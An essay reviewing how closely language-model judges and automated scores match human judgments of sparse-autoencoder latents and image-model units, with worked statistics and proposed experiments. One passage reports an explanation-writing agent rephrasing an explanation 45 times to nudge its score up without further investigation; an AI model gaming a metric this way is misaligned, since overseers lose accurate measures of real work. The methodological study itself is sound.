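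The answer format can also lower a model's scores. Jedryszek and Crook tried their test on 20 latents that each respond to a known amino acid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 17 percent of the time with a 16-token limit on its answers and 97 percent with a 512-token limit. They traced the failure to the short limit and to software that misread the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 still reached 86 percent under the short limit because it tended to reply with just a number, so the limit made Opus look far better than Sonnet when both could do the task. Paulo and Belrose report no test on latents with known patterns, which would show whether Llama 3.1 8B's 27 percent reflects poor understanding or trouble with the format.

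A model may also use different criteria from people to decide which passage is odd. When Llama 3.1 70B was asked to find one strongly activating passage among four weakly activating ones, it was right only about 13 percent of the time, well below chance. It seems to have avoided the passage with the clearest example of the pattern and picked a vaguer one. The same tendency would lower its score in the ordinary test whenever an activating passage looks less clear than the intruder. This would happen mostly in the lower deciles, where people's accuracy also falls, but Paulo and Belrose don't report whether the gap between people and models is wider there.

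If models underrated every latent by the same amount, their ranking of the latents would not change. But the number of latents counted as interpretable would still depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 percent accuracy, Jedryszek and Crook found 17 interpretable latents out of 141. Counting every latent on which Claude did significantly better than chance would have given 61. A cutoff chosen from human scores would be too strict for a model that scores the same latents lower.

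### Using several models as a check

The four larger models correlate with each other at 0.85 to 0.90 and with people at 0.76 to 0.83. Part of this difference arises because the models answered 100 items per latent and people only 10 to 20. The models may also share mistakes. If two models departed from the human scores independently, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with people. For Claude and QwQ, this product is 0.83 × 0.78, or 0.65. Dividing by the reliability of the human scores, 0.81, corrects for their noise and raises it to 0.80. The actual correlation is 0.90, so the two models do seem to depart from people in similar ways. However, the reliability is an estimate, and the gap between 0.80 and 0.90 would be smaller if the human scores were noisier than assumed. Some of the gap may also come from the models answering the same items.

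Because of these shared departures, a panel of models gains little over its best member. We can calculate how well the average of the four larger models' standardized scores would correlate with people:

(0.76 + 0.78 + 0.80 + 0.83) / √(4 + 2 × 5.25) = 0.83

The 5.25 is the sum of the six correlations among the models. The result is the same as for Claude alone. If each model's disagreements with people had been independent of the other models', the average would have reached about 0.87.

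Studies of language-model judges on other tasks have found the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

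where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges amount to 2.18 independent votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0 percent, against 71.8 percent for its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar figure for a different set of ten judges, which carry about 3.5 judges' worth of evidence. Changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

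Neither study involved latents, so their numbers don't carry over directly. They do make it unlikely that choosing models from different companies would fix the problem. Similar scores from Claude, Gemini and QwQ are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but much weaker evidence that people would agree. Disagreement among the models is more useful, because it identifies latents that people should look at first. People should also rate a small random sample of the latents on which the models agree, since mistakes that all the models share would otherwise go unnoticed.

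## Small checks of language-model judges in sparse autoencoder papers

Papers that introduce a new dictionary design or a new way of writing explanations often use a language model to score hundreds or thousands of latents. SAEBench justifies its scorer with an earlier paper's comparison to human judgments. Other papers run their own small check on 30 to 100 latents and report it in an appendix as evidence that the scorer, which they call a judge, is reliable. In four such papers from 2025 and 2026, people judged quite different things, so the checks support different uses of the scores.

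### Replacing one of three annotators

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations describe a latent's effect on the model's output. They amplified the latent while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini then read the explanation and the three sets of texts, and picked the set it judged to match. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

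To justify this use of GPT-4o mini, they ran the alternative annotator test, which comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It checks whether a model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of the group does. With annotators A, B and C, it has four steps:

1. Leave out A. For each item, compute the share of B and C who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as A.
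2. Let ρ(model) be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as A's, and ρ(A) the proportion on which A's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether ρ(model) > ρ(A) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
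4. Repeat with B and then C left out, and correct for multiple tests. The winning rate ω is the share of annotators against whom the model succeeds, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose that on 100 items A agrees better with B and C 14 times, the model agrees better 12 times, and they tie 74 times. Ties count for both, so ρ(A) is 0.88 and ρ(model) is 0.86. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is significantly smaller than an allowance of 0.15. The model therefore wins against A, even though A agreed slightly better with B and C.

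Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the task to three graduate students, using 100 latents, half from Llama-3.1 8B and half from Gemma-2 2B. With an allowance of 0.15, GPT-4o mini had a winning rate of 1 (p = 0.03), so it could replace any one of the students without much loss of agreement.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also say that GPT-4o mini outperformed the students, but the test doesn't establish this, and the p-value suggests that the student did slightly better. If 0.03 is an ordinary uncorrected p-value, the difference between the student and the model in that comparison was about 1.9 standard errors below 0.15. The standard error depends on how often one of them agrees better than the other with the remaining two students. If everyone guessed at random, this would happen on about 44 percent of items, the standard error would be 0.066, and the student would lead by about 0.02. With more agreement,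 the standard error would be smaller and the student's implied lead larger.

Passing also shows little about how well anyone does the task. When an explanation fits none of the three sets, both the students and the model have to guess. On one group of Gemma latents, GPT-4o mini picked the right set for 56.5 percent of explanations of the kind the students saw. We would expect that result if it recognized the right set 35 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The researchers knew which latent they had amplified, so they could also have compared the students' accuracy directly with the model's.

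Passing the test on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Calderon and colleagues found that models passed when judging the color of skin lesions but struggled when judging their shape. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to data where different people annotate different items. It reports that models pass in about half of the real-data setups, depending mainly on the task.

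This matters because the students saw only explanations written from the tokens that a latent promotes, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the judge to compare these with explanations written from activating text. They prompted GPT-4o mini to look for the explanation's literal words in the texts, which could favor explanations based on promoted tokens.

In their second human evaluation, which bears on this concern, six graduate students rated three kinds of explanation for 100 Gemma latents on how well they described what activates the latent and how it affects the output. Explanations based on activating text were better at describing what activates the latent, those based on promoted tokens were better at describing its effect on the output, and those that combined all the evidence were best at both. For each criterion, the automated evaluations had ranked the three kinds in the same order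 as the students did, which would happen by chance one time in six.

However, on the output side, explanations from promoted tokens did slightly worse with human annotators than the automated results had suggested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because people have trouble noticing subtle changes across many texts. We would also expect this result if GPT-4o mini were too generous to explanations that share words with the texts. Repeating the annotator test with all three kinds of explanation would help settle which account is right.

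### What matched 97.3 percent of the time

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that discourages a dictionary from spreading one concept over several latents. To score a latent, a language model writes an explanation from 15 passages, and GPT-5-mini predicts which of 15 new passages activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

The researchers paid three annotators from their university, with high-school-level English, to repeat the whole procedure on 30 latents. Each annotator read the activating passages, wrote an explanation, and used it to make 450 predictions. The annotators and the model agreed on 97.3 percent of these predictions. Because they worked from different explanations, the study shows that the two procedures give similar predictions, but not whether people would have approved of the model's explanations.

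The correlation of 0.74 comes from a different comparison, between the latents' accuracy scores from the person and from the model. It is the average of the three annotators' correlations, which were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

A high match rate can accompany either a high or a modest correlation, even when both describe the same predictions. In these invented counts, a person and a model disagree on 12 of 450 passages:

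| | Active passages common | Active passages rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "active" | 144 | 18 |
| Only the person answers "active" | 6 | 6 |
| Only the model answers "active" | 6 | 6 |
| Both answer "inactive" | 294 | 420 |
| Match rate | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Correlation between answers | 0.94 | 0.74 |

In the right-hand column, the person answers "active" only 24 times, and the model misses a quarter of those. The 420 easy agreements on inactive passages keep the match rate high despite these misses, but they add little to the correlation.

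The predictions in the C²R study were probably closer to the left-hand column. In the paper's sample prompt, for a latent about round shapes, five of the 15 passages mention something round or circular. The lower correlation more likely arises because the latents' scores are so similar. If person and model disagree once on each of 12 latents, each disagreement moves the two scores apart by 1/15. The mean squared difference D over 30 latents is then 12/30 × (1/15)², or about 0.0018. If the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, their correlation is

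r = 1 − D / (2σ²)

With σ = 0.15 the correlation is 0.96, and with σ = 0.058 it is 0.74, for exactly the same match rate.

GPT-5-mini's average scores for most of the dictionary designs are about 0.92, or roughly 14 of 15 passages correct, which leaves little room for scores to vary between latents. Even if all latents were equally easy, chance differences between sets of 15 passages would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07. Because the person and the model read the same passages, some of the 0.74 correlation may reflect the passages more than the latents. With only 30 latents, the Fisher interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.52 to 0.87.

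Jin and colleagues then rescored all the designs with GPT-5. Within each design, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, and the two models ranked the five designs in the same order. GPT-5-mini gave the new method the highest score, 0.924, but the design it builds on scored 0.921. When the researchers trained each design five times, the older design was ahead by 0.0002. They claim only that their method doesn't make latents less interpretable, and the check is adequate for that claim.

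### Identical scores on a five-point scale

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use a judge to support a stronger claim. They train a dictionary on activations from whichever layer matters most for each prediction, and report that its latents are more interpretable than those of other designs. GPT-4o reads a latent's top activating passages, describes the pattern, and assigns a score:

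| Score | Pattern in the examples |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, with no exceptions |
| 4 | Clear, with one or two exceptions |
| 3 | Clear overall, but quite a few examples don't fit |
| 2 | A broad theme without structure |
| 1 | None that GPT-4o can discern |

This rubric, like other ratings based only on activating text, can fail to reveal that a pattern is far too broad, whether GPT-4o or a person applies it.

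Human annotators scored 100 latents as a check on GPT-4o's scores. The two sets of scores were identical for 91 latents, one point apart for seven and two points apart for two. Zeng and colleagues don't state how many annotators took part or whether the annotators could see GPT-4o's answers, and they report no correlation or chance-corrected measure of agreement.

Without the distribution of scores, we can't tell how well GPT-4o separated good latents from poor ones. A judge that gave every latent a 5 could not rank them, but it would produce the same differences if people gave 91 fives, seven fours and two threes. GPT-4o's averages were between 4.15 and 4.44 for the four designs with reported values, so this extreme case is unlikely.

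GPT-4o and the annotators also sorted the latents into four types, such as those that respond to one family of words and those that respond to a concept. The paper compares only the share of latents in each type. The annotators put 31, 42, 8 and 19 percent of the latents into the four types, and GPT-4o put 33, 38, 6 and 23 percent. With these shares, they could have agreed on anywhere from none of the latents to 94 of them. Sorting at random with the same shares would give 31 percent agreement.

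The score differences limit how biased GPT-4o could be, since the annotators' average on the 100 latents can differ from GPT-4o's by at most 0.11 points. The new design scored 0.19 points higher than the next best at the paper's main setting, so GPT-4o would have to score one design too high and the other too low for bias to explain the whole gap. Random variation among latents is probably the larger concern. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a standard error of 0.11. The new design also scored highest at every other sparsity setting, so luck is a less likely explanation.

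### Two blinded researchers

The human evaluation in *From Input to Output* used only 40 latents, but it comes closest to testing whether a judge ranks explanations as people do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each latent's explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it connects the text that activates the latent with the output the latent promotes. Two researchers experienced in interpreting sparse autoencoders rated the same explanations without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings.

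DeepSeek's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched theirs in 95.0 and 92.5 percent of cases. The Fisher interval for the higher correlation is 0.66 to 0.90. The sample was stratified, which can raise the correlation if the sample has a larger share of very good and very poor explanations than an ordinary one would.

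Human ratings are particularly useful here because DeepSeek also wrote the explanations and repeatedly revised them in response to its own scores, which could favor wording that it rates too highly. When GPT-5.6-Sol reassessed explanations from a larger set of 250 latents, it agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4 percent of the same kind of pass-or-fail decisions. That is well below the researchers' rates of agreement with DeepSeek, but the samples differ, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek agrees more with people than with another model.

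### From single answers to a ranking of latents

The four checks differ in their raters and statistics as well as in their tasks:

| Check | Judge | Raters | Latents | Agreement on single answers | Correlation across latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 3 graduate students | 100 | Winning rate of 1, p = 0.03 | Not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 3 paid annotators | 30 | 97.3% | 0.74 |
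| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Number not stated | 100 | 91% | Not reported |
| *From Input to Output* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 experienced researchers | 40 | 95.0% and 92.5% | 0.81 and 0.78 |

Jin and colleagues' paid recruits seem to be the annotators most independent of the research. Their three annotators answered the same items, so the researchers could run the alternative annotator test without collecting new data, provided they accounted for each latent having 15 predictions grouped under it.

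Passing that test would not show that GPT-5-mini ranks latents as people do, because the ranking depends on which latents they disagree on. Suppose a judge and a person each make 15 predictions for each of 100 latents. They agree on every prediction for 90 latents, but for each of the other ten, which depend on context, the judge gets four passages wrong that the person gets right. They match on 1,460 of 1,500 predictions, or 97.3 percent. If the person gets every passage right for those ten latents and at least 13 right for each of the others, the ten rank at the top by the person's scores and at the bottom by the judge's.

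If such latents make up 10 percent of one dictionary and 30 percent of another, the same errors will lower the second dictionary's average by about 0.05 more than the first's. That is more than four times the gap between the first and fourth designs in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

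## Explanations written by people and scored by models

In most of the checks so far, people judged latents directly or judged explanations that a model had written. In another kind of test, people write the explanations and a model scores them. If automated scores track what people value in an explanation, a careful expert's explanations should score well. In 2023 people's explanations scored slightly above GPT-4's, but by 2026 experts' explanations were scoring far below those of a small, cheap model. The models, the writers' tools and the writers' aims all changed over that time, so the trend is hard to interpret without considering what the writers were trying to do.

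### Opposite results in May 2023

The contractors who judged GPT-4's explanations for OpenAI also wrote their own, which had an average simulation score of 0.18, against 0.15 for GPT-4's. OpenAI concluded that "even GPT‑4 gives worse explanations than humans". The lead was small, but people scored higher even though GPT-4 was also the simulator. OpenAI could raise GPT-4's scores by asking it for possible counterexamples and having it revise its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them, so GPT-4 might have outscored people with more work on its explanations.

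The same month, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, got the opposite result on BERT, an older language model from Google. They studied "transformer factors", which come from an earlier form of dictionary learning and play the same role as latents. Yun and colleagues had labeled some of these factors by hand in 2021, which gave 31 human explanations to compare with new ones by GPT-3. To score an explanation, GPT-3 writes ten sentences related to it and ten unrelated ones. If f is the factor's response to a text and σ is the standard deviation of f over ordinary text, then

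score = [average f on related text − average f on unrelated text] / σ

GPT-3's explanations averaged 1.6 and the human ones 1.0. GPT-3's scored higher for 19 of the 31 factors (61 percent), which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.28). Singh and colleagues conclude only that the two sets can be of similar quality, and their full list of scores supports that caution. GPT-3's higher average comes from two factors. Without them, the human explanations average 1.1 and GPT-3's 1.0. GPT-3 also had an advantage because it wrote five explanations per factor and the method kept the highest-scoring one. If all six explanations of a factor were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of GPT-3's five would beat the human one five times in six, or 83 percent of the time.

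The individual scores show how much depends on the text that GPT-3 writes from an explanation:

| Human explanation (shortened) | Score | GPT-3's explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, vegetation | 6.26 | Trees | 5.04 |
| "Left" as a verb: leaving, exiting | 4.44 | Leaving or being left | 0.90 |
| "Mind" as a noun, with a definition | 0.77 | Thinking, remembering and having memories | 11.19 |
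| Past tense | −0.77 | People, places or things | −0.04 |
| Consecutive nouns, as in a list | −0.83 | Aspects of culture, such as art, music and history | 9.83 |

In both the second and third rows, the two explanations mean nearly the same thing, but one scores several times higher than the other. The person's explanation scores higher in one row and GPT-3's in the other. The last two rows point to a more systematic problem. GPT-3 was told to write phrases "similar to the concept of" the explanation. Given "past tense", it could easily write phrases about grammar or about the past, when the test needs phrases in the past tense. Human labels for grammar and layout mostly scored near or below zero. In the last row, GPT-3's explanation is a list of nouns, and phrases written from it may well be lists too. If so, the explanation scored 9.83 because the factor responds to lists, as the human label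 says.

Singh and colleagues validated their score on 54 artificial units, each built to respond to a known keyphrase. The method recovered the right explanation for 88 percent of them, and explanations with higher scores were more often right. But nearly all the keyphrases were topics or attitudes, such as "related to math", so the test provides little evidence about labels for grammar and layout. One of the failures was a unit for ungrammatical text, which GPT-3 explained as "language".

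### Whether the writer could see the score

In July 2024, one EleutherAI researcher wrote explanations for 35 latents from a dictionary for GPT-2, while language models explained 350. Llama 3 70B scored both sets by detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI reported that people and models find similar explanations, but 35 latents are too few to establish a close match. If detection scores varied about as much as they did in EleutherAI's later study, with a standard deviation of 0.16, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. EleutherAI also warned that people don't always write explanations with these scores in mind, and that explanations people find good may need a different kind of score.

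In October 2024, the research organization Transluce removed that difficulty by letting the human writer try for a high score. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted explanations for all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Simulation with a large prompted model was too slow, so they trained a small model to match the neurons' real activations. They trained the first version on randomly chosen explanations from an explainer. They then used it to select the best explanation for each of about 2,000 new neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

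Four experts then wrote explanations for a few neurons each. The one with consistently higher scores, who was one of the researchers, went on to explain 100 random neurons. This annotator saw the same pool of top-activating passages as the explainer, could check a draft's score and revise it, and wrote about three explanations per neuron in an average of 3.6 minutes. The explainer, a version of GPT-4o mini trained on high-scoring explanations, wrote 25 per neuron. For both, the researchers kept the explanation that scored highest on one set of passages and compared the winners on another set. They did this with the trained simulator and again with Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training for the task:

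| Simulator | Average, automated | Average, human | Neurons where automated scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

The second row matters because the trained simulator was trained on explanations much like the ones it was scoring. It could have picked up patterns in the explainer's phrasing that a person wouldn't know about, and Choi and colleagues warn that it may therefore give higher scores to explanations that people find harder to interpret. If this effect had produced most of the lead, the lead should have nearly vanished with the prompted simulator. It was about 11 percent of the human score with the trained simulator and 12 percent with the prompted one. The p-value in the second row implies an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07 for the difference of 0.04,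 so it is still possible that the effect produced some of the lead with the trained simulator.

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If the scores of different explanations for one neuron are roughly normally distributed, the best of 25 is on average about 1.1 standard deviations above the best of three. A standard deviation of 0.05 would be enough to produce a lead of 0.06. Scores can vary far more than that. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" and "stab", five explanations from an untrained explainer scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The annotator's three attempts were successive revisions, so the best of them probably scored higher than the best of three random draws would have. Still, a fairer test would compare people's explanations with the best of three automated ones.

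An annotator whom the researchers had chosen for scoring well, and who could see the score, reached 90 percent of the automated average. That may be the most useful result for this purpose.

### Experts who looked beyond the examples

In a 2026 study posted on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first read the explanations that EleutherAI's Delphi software had produced for 50 latents from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each explanation to cover most of the latent's activations, take one or two short sentences, hold for edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen explanations (38 percent) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described input patterns for latents that seemed to be about predicting the next token. Two were false, including "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u".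 The other three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time expressions for a latent that they could describe in 14 words.

They then built an agent to do better. It could look at weaker activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the latent to see what the model wrote, and score its own drafts. For a human comparison, interpretability researchers explained latents with the tools on Neuronpedia, where they could also test sentences of their own and amplify a latent. They wrote to satisfy the five criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the Delphi and agent explanations and did the scoring. These are the average scores for the 27 latents that all three explained:

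| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Highest overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 latent |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 latents |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 latents |

The experts' explanations score 27 points below Delphi's on detection and 20 below on fuzzing, but less than two below on embedding, which only measures similarity. They therefore seem to mention the right subject matter but to be hard for Claude to apply. This evidence is only suggestive, because embedding scores barely differ between the three methods and have agreed poorly with human ratings elsewhere.

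The evidence is stronger for one latent, which Delphi explained as the phrase "so far". That explanation scored 97.5 percent on detection. The experts' explanation, which named "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and said which word in each phrase is active, scored 59 percent. If the test had equal numbers of active and inactive passages, as Delphi's usually does, Claude must have accepted at least 95 percent of the active ones when using Delphi's explanation, so nearly all of them presumably contained "so far". A reader following the experts' explanation would accept those passages too. Even if the experts were wrong about "thus far" and "to date", random passages so rarely contain these phrases that the mistake would barely lower the score. The experts' explanation should have scored about as well as Delphi's, so Claude must have failed to apply it.

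The experts found that another latent anticipates a next token related to applications, and their explanation scored 55 percent on detection. Delphi's explanation described patterns in the input and scored 85.5 percent, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider it wrong. A third explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing, well below chance, even though it held up when the researchers tested it by hand.

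Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts scored badly because they tried to account for weak activations, which make up over 98 percent of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. Doing so requires qualifications that would make an explanation harder to apply. Their own breakdown gives this account little support. The experts trailed Delphi by 19.5 points overall on the five latents whose activation falls mostly on a single token, which should need few qualifications. They trailed by 16.7 on the five whose activation is most spread out. The difference between these gaps means little with so few latents in each group, but the experts clearly scored well below Delphi on simple latents too.

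The researchers also take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that poor latents limit how high any method can score. Consistent with this, the best available scores fell from 91.6 percent for the most concentrated latents to 76.7 percent for the most spread out. But the experts' low scores don't rule out higher ones, particularly since Claude misapplied at least one of their explanations. A simple script that tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached a ceiling.

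Visitors to Neuronpedia noticed similar failures much earlier. Lin set up the site's first version as a word game. Players saw the passages that most activated a GPT-2 neuron, then voted for an explanation or wrote their own. In undated comments on the site, one user complains that "the correct answer got a very low ranking", and another points to an incorrect explanation from GPT that scored more points. One says their own explanation has the top score but another player's is better. Another had to replace a slightly better answer with one that the site would show as beating GPT. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to comment on a score that annoys them than on one that seems fair. But the player who preferred someone else's explanation to their own top-scoring one had no obvious reason to be biased against the score.

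### If the models' explanations are better

Automated explanations might score higher because they are better. Choi and colleagues' results fit this best, since the annotator and the explainer worked from the same examples toward the same score, and the winning explanations had to predict activations on new passages. A language model can also produce 25 candidate explanations without the fatigue a person would face. Human judgments of explanations for image models add a little support. Atkinson and Feucht describe a comparison between MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons in image models, and people given the same tools and instructions. On artificial neurons with known answers, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations.

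The "so far" latent doesn't fit, and neither do the explanations that Parkhamchuk and Payne judged wrong. But Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria themselves and knew which explanations came from Delphi, so their judgments need an independent check.

The most direct check would be to have people compare the two sets of explanations without knowing the source of each. For each latent, raters who had written none of the explanations would choose the better of two, one from each set, shown in random order. They would also see passages from the whole activation range and inactive passages that resemble the active ones. If raters truly preferred one source 65 percent of the time, the study would need about 85 latents for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. With 27 latents, it could reliably detect only a preference of about 76 percent or more.

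Raters might recognize a model's explanations by their wording, so it would help to add a test that doesn't depend on their preferences. Other people would see only one explanation per latent and answer the same detection items as Claude. If Delphi's explanations also helped people more than the experts' did, that would be strong evidence that they better describe when a latent is active. If the experts' explanations helped people more, the problem would be with the scorer.

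### If the scorer favors a style

The scorer might instead give higher scores to a certain way of writing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that as they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's, because explanations in that style scored well. On one latent, the agent rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row without investigating the latent any further, and improved the score by about two percentage points. The low scores for grammatical labels in Singh and colleagues' study are also consistent with this, since a label can be accurate but hard for GPT-3 to turn into suitable text.

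The high-scoring explanations seem to be ones that a scorer can check against a passage without working through conditions or exceptions. Long lists of tokens are probably not what they have in common, or at least not all of it. Delphi's explanation for the "so far" latent is just that phrase. The agent's explanations are typically shorter and more readable than Delphi's, yet score only about two points lower overall. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a neuron for reinforcement learning, the human explanation lists seven terms and scores 0.74, while the automated one lists three and scores 0.83.

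To separate style from content, researchers could rewrite each explanation in the other style without changing its claims. An editor would turn the experts' explanations into short statements like Delphi's, and write Delphi's claims out in the experts' more qualified manner. The same scorer would then grade all four versions on the same passages. Suppose the average detection scores were as follows:

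| | In the experts' style | In Delphi's style |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' claims | 58% | 80% |
| Delphi's claims | 65% | 85% |

Changing the style raises these invented scores by 22 and 20 points, while changing the claims raises them by only 7 and 5, so style would account for most of the gap. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) already uses many of the methods such an experiment would need. It scores each explanation and three paraphrases of it on the same unseen passages, always with Gemini Flash as scorer, and in another condition limits explanations to ten words. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, so their wording may suit it. The paper suggests using a different model to write them in future, and for expert explanations a human editor would be even safer.

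### If people aim at something else

People's explanations might also score lower because people are trying to convey something the score doesn't measure. The latent that anticipates words about applications is a clear example. In 2024, EleutherAI described a similar latent that is active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but promotes "she", "her" and related words. They give its true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". To use that explanation in a detection test, the scorer would have to guess where another language model is about to predict such a pronoun. The audit by Huang and colleagues is consistent with this, since high-scoring explanations seldom identified neurons with the expected effect on the output.

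Output effects can explain only a small part of the experts' deficit, though. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of latents are better explained by their output. On the latent about applications, the experts trailed Delphi by 30.5 points on detection. If they trailed by that much on every latent better explained by its output, those latents would account for about 4.6 points of the 27-point average gap. Even a 50-point deficit on each would account for only 7.5 points.

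Writing for other aims, such as readability or coverage of rare cases, should lower detection scores only a little if the explanation still correctly describes when the latent is active. These aims could explain why an expert's extra care doesn't raise the score, but not why the average is so close to chance. A scorer that handles qualified explanations badly therefore seems the more likely main cause of the 2026 results, with neglected output effects lowering scores further for a minority of latents.

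Gur-Arieh and colleagues had graduate students match explanations to text generated with a latent amplified. An experiment on output effects could repeat this task with explanations written by both people and models. If the experts' explanations led to more correct choices than Delphi's but still scored lower on detection, the experts would have conveyed something real that detection misses.

Researchers could also test the effect of the writers' aims directly. Choi and colleagues' annotator wrote for the score and scored close to the automated average, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote for readers and scored far below the automated explanations. But the two studies also used different units, scoring tasks and scorers. A direct test would give experts the same latents and tools and randomly assign them to write either for the highest detection score or for a colleague who needs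 to understand the latent. If the experts writing for the score matched Delphi's scores, and blind raters still preferred the explanations written for a colleague, then choosing explanations by their detection scores would be making them worse for human readers.

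## Automated and human scores for image-model features

Text studies that report a correlation between human and model judgments across latents had people judge at most 105 latents. Image-model studies have collected much more human data, because people can compare pictures at a glance. The two largest image studies cover neurons and similar units, and a smaller one covers latents.

### A similarity model in place of people

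Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a test that needs no written explanation. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024 as *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. In the test, which Borowski and colleagues devised in 2021, a participant sees a set of images that strongly activate a unit and a set that activate it least. The participant then sees one new image of each kind and chooses the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Like the intruder test on text, this measures whether people can understand a unit from examples alone.

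The human answers came from an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which compared nine image models. It covered 767 units with about 30 participants for each, and cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit.

For the automated version, Zimmermann and colleagues used DreamSim, an image-similarity model designed to match human perception. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to the images in a set E. With E⁺ as the strongly activating set and E⁻ as the other, the method computes

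Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

for both new images. The probability of a correct choice is σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where q⁺ is the strongly activating new image, q⁻ is the other, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The machine interpretability score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of new images.

Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating set and 0.30 to the other set, and q⁻ has 0.28 and 0.32. The two values of Δ are 0.20 and −0.04, a difference of 0.24. The paper gives α as 0.16, but if similarities lie between −1 and 1, multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a score above 0.66, and many units score far higher. Dividing by 0.16 gives a plausible score of 0.82 for this example, so the researchers probably divided. They chose α on 5 percent of the units to match the range of the human scores, and fitted nothing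 else to the human data.

Across units, the machine and human scores correlated at 0.80 (Fisher interval 0.77 to 0.82). The human scores are noisy because each unit has only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect automated score would reach a correlation of only 0.82. A better automated score could therefore raise the correlation only slightly on this task.

The automated and human scores, averaged by model, correlated at 0.98, with a Fisher interval of 0.90 to nearly 1 if we treat the nine models as independent. This shows that an automated score can rank groups of units much as people do, and text studies lack such evidence for whole dictionaries. It doesn't show that the score can rank groups that are very close. The researchers later scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, and the models' averages ran only from about 0.80 to 0.91. With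 about 85 units per model, as in the human data, two models would have to differ by roughly 0.04 for us to tell them apart reliably using human answers, and most neighbors in the ranking of 835 must be far closer than that.

Zimmermann and colleagues also made predictions before collecting any human answers. They took the units in the models GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, and picked the 42 with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The machine scores averaged 0.99 for the high group in both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They then gave the test to 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The human scores were in the predicted order and close to the predicted values.

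Groups this far apart are easy to rank correctly. The close match between the human and DreamSim scores is more impressive, because it counts against the worry that a model might use patterns people can't see. If DreamSim had relied on such patterns, we would expect people to score lower than it did on the units it scored at 0.99.

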